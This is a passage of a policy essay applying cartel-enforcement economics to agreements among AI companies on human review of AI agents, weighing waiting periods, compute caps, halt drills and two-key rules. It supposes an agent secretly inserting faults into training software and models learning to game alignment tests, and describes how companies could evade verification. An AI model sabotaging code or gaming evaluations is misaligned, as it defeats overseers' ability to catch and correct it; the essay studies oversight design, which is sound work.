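A cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid, ran into this problem and found a way around it. Its members first tried to hold prices at a target. When prices fell, the European members blamed the American company ADM, whose representative answered that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was overproducing. The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's sales figures every month, and agreed that any company that sold more than its share would have to buy lysine from those that sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain that the monthly, company-by-company figures removed two of the three conditions. The railway cartel had also collected figures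 on its members' market shares.

For AI companies, the equivalent would be periodic reports on each company from an embedded evaluator. These would help even if they were no more accurate than public signs of progress, because they would show which company to punish.

Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had people play a repeated market game with noisy prices, and varied how long they had to wait before changing their output. Being able to react quickly should help players collude when they can see everything, but it did not help under imperfect monitoring. The players were choosing output in a laboratory, so the result is weak evidence of how an AI company's managers would behave.

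### What rivals are better off not knowing

Detailed reports can also help a company decide when to cheat. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) examines why some cartels went out of their way to share less information. Members of a graphite cartel passed around a calculator and each secretly entered its sales, so they learned only the total. Three other cartels gave their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregates. These cartels were plainly illegal anyway, so a wish to comply with the law can hardly explain why they shared less.

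Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish three effects of transparency in a cartel. It makes cheating easier to detect and helps members set the best prices for current conditions, but it also helps each member choose the most profitable time and place to cheat. This third effect outweighs the other two when members divide the world into home markets and promise to stay out of one another's. A member would notice a rival selling in its home market even without transparency, so information about the rival's past prices and sales mainly helps it judge when entering the rival's market would be most profitable.

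*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a group of companies that rigged auctions. When the group feared defection, it kept the planned winning bid secret from the members who were supposed to lose. A member who wanted to steal the contract had to guess how low to bid, and might break the agreement without winning anything.

The result for home markets doesn't carry over fully to human oversight, because a rival's violation isn't obvious. Companies need some transparency to detect it. But they don't need to know how well a rival's research is going, and knowing could weaken the agreement. If a company learned that its rival was three months from finishing a much stronger model, it would know exactly when to stop reviewing its own agents' work, and it might decide that the agreement would soon be worthless.

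An evaluator who wanted to preserve an oversight agreement would therefore report how much review each company's changes received and withhold as much as possible about what those changes achieved. METR published nearly the opposite about Anthropic.

### Punishing the cheater and nobody else

In the trigger strategy, an honest company retaliates against a cheater by dropping its own oversight. Retaliating in kind makes sense for a cartel, where a price war at least benefits customers. But unreviewed AI agents could cause an accident that hurts the cheater, the company that retaliated and many people outside both companies.

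The risk of such an accident makes the threat harsher but less believable. Suppose the risk lowers P, the payoff when both cheat, from 1 to −1. If retaliation were certain, the threat would now work with a detection lag of up to 21 months instead of 13.5. But a company that kept its reviewers while its rival cheated would get 0, which is better than −1, so it would prefer not to retaliate. A rival that knew this would have little reason to expect retaliation.

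The cheater might also fail to notice the retaliation, since dropping human review leaves little trace. A company could announce its retaliation, but then one that wanted to drop its reviewers anyway could accuse a rival of cheating as an excuse. Penalties aimed at the cheater avoid most of these problems.

| Retaliation | Who suffers | Can the cheater see it? | Can a mistake be undone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
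| Dropping one's own human review | Potentially everyone | Perhaps not | Slowly, by rebuilding the review team |
| A fine | The cheater | Yes | Yes, by repaying it |
| Cancelled contracts | The cheater and its customers | Yes | Partly, since customers may have gone elsewhere |
| Withheld chips | The cheater and its chip suppliers | Yes | Partly, since lost time stays lost |

Theory also favours punishing only the cheater. *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales* studies markets where companies can see one another's sales but not their prices. It shows that, in a class of these markets, companies can't sustain any collusion by punishing everyone alike, but they can if those that exceed their quotas have to compensate the others. Compensation might work for AI companies too, though it would give those that keep the promise a reason to exaggerate their rivals' lapses.

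A fine has to grow faster than the detection lag. Suppose a company gains G a month by skipping review, and has to stop and pay when others find out after L months. With the same discount factor as before, the fine must be at least:

G × (1 ÷ dᴸ − 1) ÷ (1 − d)

If the company gains $50 million a month, the fine needed to deter it is about $200 million if the cheating is discovered after 3.5 months, $850 million after a year and $5.3 billion after three years. The fine has to exceed the gains because the company gives less weight to a distant fine than to early gains. If half of all cheaters escaped discovery, each fine would have to double. Volkswagen's $4.3 billion settlement with the US Justice Department shows that penalties of this size are possible. But a company can't pay more than it has, and one that expected to win the whole AI race might consider even a $5.3 billion fine worth paying.

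Customers can cancel contracts quickly, but a government that relies on a company's AI for defence may be reluctant to punish its own supplier.

Withholding chips counters the secret lead by slowing the cheater down, whereas dropping human review helps honest companies catch up by taking the same risks as the cheater. If a company needed 29,000 new chips for its next training run, losing access to them could delay it by more time than it had gained from months of skipping review. The company could still use the chips it already had, and it could keep the model it had trained with unreviewed software unless the agreement required it to withdraw the model.

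This threat isn't symmetrical between states. A government that controls the supply of advanced chips can threaten one that doesn't, but others can believe its own promise only if it is vulnerable to some other penalty.

### When there are more than two parties

With only two companies, each knows to suspect the other when something looks wrong. With six, a warning sign about the whole industry doesn't show which company cheated, and a company that retaliates by dropping its own oversight punishes up to four innocent companies along with the cheater.

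The risk of a false alarm also grows with time and with the number of companies. Under the monthly rule in the earlier example, an honest company has a 3.3% chance of triggering retaliation each month. If one company's failure ended the agreement for everyone, two honest companies would have a 55% chance of losing it within a year, and six would have a 91% chance. If retaliation fell only on the company that failed its checks, the other five could keep the agreement going.

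Stigler found that a cartel member's total incentive to cheat grows roughly in proportion to the number of its rivals, because it can take a few customers from each unnoticed. In one example with ten sellers and 100 customers, a seller could increase its sales without arousing suspicion by 5.4% if it took customers from one rival, or by about 50% if it took them from all nine. If the nine pooled their information, the seller could gain only about 29%. However, one of the companies sharing information may itself be secretly cheating.

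Stigler's figures depend on customers switching between sellers, so they don't apply directly to human oversight. But AI companies could also benefit from pooling evidence. One company might have hired a former reviewer from a suspected cheater, another might have noticed a strange jump in the abilities of the suspected cheater's models, and an evaluator might have found three changes that nobody had read. Each clue could have an innocent explanation, but together they might justify a closer inspection.

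Stigler also argued that agreement is harder when the members lack a clear common policy, and gave "directions of research" as an example. Companies that use agents in different ways may disagree about what counts as adequate review, and the more companies there are, the harder it will be to find one standard for all of them.

### When an agreement to slow down looks like a cartel

In September 2026 four people sued AI companies, alleging that they had formed something like a cartel. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on the Sherman Act, the 1890 American law against agreements that restrain trade. The complaint draws on the companies' own public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

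The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they allege most of the coordination took place on 12 September. That day Amodei published the essay that called for a slowdown and proposed embedded evaluators, and the heads of the other companies publicly agreed. The complaint also cites the July statement in which AI company employees described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement to slow down harms consumers because their subscriptions are less valuable if the companies progress more slowly than they would under competition.

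They complain that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma have reason to avoid doing that.

Amodei had foreseen legal trouble and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Both remarks are now part of the antitrust case.

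The suit concerns the pace of development, and a promise of human review isn't necessarily a promise to go slower. But careful review does slow development, so subscribers could make a similar argument against a joint oversight commitment. The most helpful enforcement methods might look especially suspicious. Rivals who gave monthly figures to a central body, and made violators compensate the rest, would be copying the lysine cartel. Stigler noted in 1964 that dividing up customers was one of the most efficient ways to enforce a price agreement, but also an obvious violation of the Sherman Act.

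Lawyers disagree about how much joint safety work antitrust law already allows. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for it than the debate over a waiver suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether such cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance from regulators.

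The government has given the companies little encouragement. In September, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or protecting their position against newcomers, according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

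A law that required human review and let a regulator fine violators would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything or punish one another. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. However, President Trump has rejected the industry's calls for it, and an American law wouldn't bind a Chinese company working in China. No regulator has authority over states, so an oversight agreement between them would still depend on the threat of retaliation.

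## Would a different promise be easier to check?

Fines and retaliation both depend on somebody noticing the violation, so companies and states might do better to replace promises of human review with *proxy commitments*, which are promises about something easier to observe. Several proposals from November 2026 could serve as proxies, although they were mainly intended to slow AI development. A company could keep any of these promises exactly while its engineers stopped reading what its agents do.

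### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the abilities of future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

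Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of investor pressure to release models. Amodei said the company might extend the wait over time.

A waiting period involves far fewer events than human review does. A company that trains four major models a year has four waits, while an agent that makes 400 changes every working day makes about 100,000 a year. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how an auditor could time each wait:

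1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints. It sends the auditor a hash of any checkpoint it may want to use, much as a state would hand over hashes of its attack records.
2. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer may test the checkpoint for safety and continue training it, but may not put it to any other use inside the company.
3. When the time is up, the developer may use the checkpoint for its research.

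An auditor who found a model in use could then calculate its hash and look up when the company had filed it. annawang would start with a 10-day wait and perhaps extend it to 90. The rule would cover any checkpoint substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If each checkpoint were compared only with the one before it, a company could avoid the rule by taking small steps, since ten improvements of 3% each compound to 34%.

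Anthropic's 14 days run from the end of training, and the company itself judges when training has ended. Under annawang's rule, the 14 days would run from the day the auditor receives the hash, so a company that filed late would only lengthen its own wait.

The hash doesn't show what the model did in the meantime. A company could put a new model to work in minutes, just as it could switch off human approval. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) lists what an auditor would have to rule out. The company might run the new model on computing power that the auditor doesn't know about, disguise internal research as work for a customer, or use another company's newer model. An auditor therefore can't check even a simple waiting period without accounting for all of the company's computing power.

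*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that a company not use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Everyone could see when the 90 days began, and outsiders could test the model during that time, which they can't do with a model that stays in-house. Somebody would still have to check that the company didn't use the model before its release and that the public version was the same as the internal one.

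None of these versions requires people to review anything. During a 60-day wait, the company's previous model could make about 17,000 changes to the training software, and nobody would have to read them. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research would continue with a model only slightly behind the new one. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both sets of estimates come from forecasting models by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they don't independently confirm each other.

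A delay can help oversight if the company uses the time for it. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said this let the company put more people on security work, and that they fixed more than 18,000 flaws in its systems. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The extra security work was probably worth more than the delay, but a company could keep to a waiting period without doing any such work.

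### Accounting for computing power

A company could instead promise to limit the share of its computing power that it spends on making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which this share falls from 66% to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Outsiders would see a published breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. The company and its auditor would produce it in four steps:

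1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, including how many chip-hours the job used, when it ran, and who or what started it.
2. **Classification.** People and AI systems sort the jobs into research that improves capabilities and everything else. Research that improves both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities research. The company also converts different kinds of chips into a common unit and estimates how much computing power sat idle.
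3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, its methods, the discrepancies it couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that it didn't count as capabilities research, drawn at random, with larger projects more likely to come up.
4. **Verification.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could verify a real slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. A company could leave some of its computing power out of the records or put work in the wrong category. Staff might also do this without their leaders' knowledge. Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then.

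If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with 100,000 chips could hide the use of 6,000. With those 6,000 chips, it would need about 16 months to do the training run that took 29,000 chips 100 days in the earlier example. A check with a 6% error would therefore expose most secret attempts at a large training run. It would be much too imprecise to expose secret research on algorithms, because developers have come up with many important algorithms using less computing power than eight chips provide.

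In a version on their group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion* (a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They published the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in its details. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long term.

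A company could stay within a 15% cap and still let its agents design, run and approve all of its research. But the logs would contain some evidence about oversight. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the record of each research job lists its owner, the agent that started it, and any agents and jobs it started in turn. An auditor could follow these records back to the last decision a person made. If 90% of a month's research traced back to a single paragraph of instructions, the auditor could start by questioning the person who wrote it.

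A cap could also leave more time for careful review. If an agent proposes 4,000 changes a day, 25 engineers working eight-hour days have three minutes for each. If the company cut capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its computing power, and the number of changes fell in proportion, the engineers would have about ten minutes for each. But the company could instead keep the three-minute reviews and dismiss two-thirds of the engineers.

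### Thirty-five seconds to stop

A promise to keep the power to stop AI systems is easier to test. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI"控制室"* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that each job must get permission whenever it requests more output from a model. Once somebody orders the job to stop, the system refuses the next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests by default.

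An embedded evaluator could test this with a drill, by choosing a running job at random, ordering the company to stop it and timing how long that takes. The evaluator could also switch off Control Room and check that the jobs it controls stop. The results would be hard to fake as long as the company didn't know in advance which job the evaluator would choose. Repeating the drill every month would show whether the company was keeping the system in working order.

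But the 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene, which may be long after something goes wrong. Suppose an agent works continuously, making 400 changes a day. If it starts inserting faults at eight on Friday evening and nobody looks until eight on Monday morning, it will have made 1,000 changes before the 35 seconds start. Stopping the agent doesn't remove those changes from the training software.

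The decision to stop also needn't involve a person. 凤凰网 reports that AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of models in training, and can pause a job themselves if the risk is high enough. This may well be safer than waiting for an engineer to wake up, but it means a company could pass every drill with no human on the loop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, likewise relies on close monitoring of models the company uses internally. The quality of that monitoring matters more than the last 35 seconds. Outside testers found vulnerabilities in it in July.

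A better drill would start timing earlier, when the evaluator plants a harmless fault in an agent's work without telling anyone, and finish when the job stops. The evaluator would also record whether it was a person or software that noticed the fault. Unlike the other proxies, this would directly measure how well a company keeps humans on the loop, at least for the kinds of faults evaluators think to plant.

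### Two keys, or no drones

Limits on hardware can make some violations visible. As Altmann noted, inspectors could check a ban on all armed drones without reading any software. They would have more trouble with small drones, because soldiers can quickly attach a grenade to a commercial quadcopter. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI in mobile weapons to face "severe political challenges". An outright ban would not need such detailed rules, but many countries would have to give up weapons they already own.

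Even a perfect ban on armed drones would only ensure that a person is near the weapon. A pilot in a cockpit could still fire at whatever target the computer marked, with no more thought than an analyst who approves a target in 20 seconds.

Rules that require two people to act have a similar limit. In an American Minuteman missile base, two officers must turn their launch keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. An inspector could easily measure that distance. But the officers confirm only that the launch order is genuine, not that it is wise, so the rule can stop a rogue officer but not a president who relies on a faulty warning system.

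AI companies could require two engineers to turn keys before each large training run. This would take little effort, since there are only a few such runs a year, and a camera could record who was there. It might also improve the decision a little. If each engineer had a 30% chance of noticing a fault and they checked independently, there would be a 51% chance that at least one of them noticed it. That chance would be lower if each assumed the other had looked carefully.

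Using two keys for every change would occupy 50 engineers instead of 25, assuming 400 changes a day and half an hour per change. People who turn a key sixteen times a day may also start doing it by reflex, as users of coding agents do when they approve requests.

### Easier to measure, further from human control

The table compares the work of checking each promise at a company that trains four major models a year. The number of drills is only an example.

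| Promise | What inspectors would check in a year | Could the company keep it while nobody reads its agents' work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait 60 days before using a new model for research | Four models, and all computing power during each wait | Yes |
| Spend at most 15% of computing power on capabilities research | 26 reports and the logs behind them | Yes |
| Stop any job within 35 seconds | 12 drills | Yes |
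| Have two people start every large training run | Four starts | Yes, if two people turn up with keys |
| Have a person approve every change | A sample of 100,000 approvals | Yes, if people click without reading |
| Have engineers who understand the work | 68 comprehension audits of 45 hours each | Only if the audits are too easy |

The easiest promises to check concern a few events that have a date or leave a physical trace. Human control depends on what many people think about many decisions, so a promise that comes closer to ensuring it usually requires inspectors to examine more events and understand each one better.

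Companies may also start working towards the measure instead of its purpose. Dean and Larsen warn that this can happen to compute accounts without anyone intending to deceive. A team that needs more computing power might sincerely come to regard its project as safety research. A company that has to pass halt drills may spend a year cutting the time it takes to halt its agents from 35 seconds to five, when it would have done better to hire people to watch them over the weekend.

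The trade-off isn't strict, since a drill with a planted fault is fairly easy to time and also reveals a good deal about oversight. Proxies could also support each other. For example, an auditor with complete records of computing power could detect both early use of a new model and excessive research. But a company could satisfy all four proxies even if people started the training run and made no further decisions.

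### Claims too vague to check

Cotra argued in September 2026 that talk of verifying AI companies' safety claims is premature, because their claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests.

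Cotra therefore wants outsiders to focus on producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about what might go wrong at a company and test them, as scientists do, instead of checking a list of the company's own claims. To study human oversight, an investigator might hypothesize that engineers miss most faults in long code changes, then test this by planting faults.

This argument is strong when applied to a claim such as "our models are under meaningful human oversight", but weaker when applied to a promise to wait 14 days, which an auditor could check without any theory of AI risk. Cotra's point still applies to what the wait achieves, because nobody knows whether 14 days, or 90, is long enough to find a dangerous flaw in a new model.

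Even the proxies have unclear boundaries. Anthropic promised not to apply a new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", and someone will have to decide whether that includes fixing a bug in the training software. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing AI development means or how to implement it, and worries that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one first.

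Better tools would help with some of this. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would set up hardware for testing, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to start their own programmes, and Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work. IFP favours policies that would be worth having even if automated AI research turned out to pose little risk.

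The work is at an early stage. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) describes a small group of engineers developing the technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that waiting for a treaty before paying for such tools would be a mistake. Without them, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The tools would let data centres go back to permitted work, so governments would give up less by signing.

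Most of these projects concern chips, though, and would do little to show whether engineers understand what they approve. Research on that question would be cheap by comparison. The proposed trial of 22 comprehension audits would take auditors and staff about 1,150 hours. Even at $300 an hour, it would cost $345,000, or 0.4% of the budget IFP suggests for CAISI.

### Promises that nobody inspects

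Until the tools exist, companies and states have to decide whether to make promises that others can't check. Amodei thinks such promises can spread good practices through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The evidence is his own recollection, and as Anthropic's chief executive he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require inspectors.

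A promise can also make people inside the organisation more likely to enforce it. An engineer whose manager orders them to stop reviewing changes can object more easily if the company has publicly promised human review, and a journalist has a better story if the engineer leaks the order. Dean and Larsen expect that publishing compute figures would make companies check themselves, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't lying. That effect would be stronger if the figures appeared in a financial filing, where false statements carry legal liability, rather than in a blog post.

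Arms control offers some evidence that promises can work without inspectors. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, though American officials later complained that Russia hadn't finished its part. Tannenwald (2007), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that a norm against using nuclear weapons has restrained American leaders since 1945, beyond what fear of retaliation explains. However, everyone would know if a state broke that norm, while people outside a company might not notice if its engineers stopped reading the AI's work.

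The opposing view is that unverified promises penalise whoever keeps them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 without agreeing on inspections. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it had prepared in secret. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but needed until the following April to resume atmospheric tests. President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had a worse result, because the United States gave up its offensive programme while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own.

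AI companies face the same danger. An honest company that keeps 25 engineers on review while its rivals quietly drop theirs could lose customers and, eventually, influence over how the industry develops. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". IFP therefore says that policies shouldn't systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.

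How much a party loses by keeping a promise depends on how much it promised. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argue that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. Agreements that require substantial sacrifice need enforcement. Bush and Gorbachev each had their own reasons to withdraw short-range weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed. Anthropic's 14-day wait similarly requires little sacrifice from the company, which makes it easier to believe but limits what it can achieve.

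Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects this kind of caution. Even if there were six more generations of models before AI escaped human control, waiting 14 days for each would gain only 84 days. Häggström criticises Amodei for not adopting the longer wait even without guarantees from rivals, and argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, unconditionally. The disagreement is partly about what rivals would do. A company that stopped alone might gain the world very little time if its rivals carried on at the same speed, but if some of them followed, even a promise that nobody can check might be worth making.
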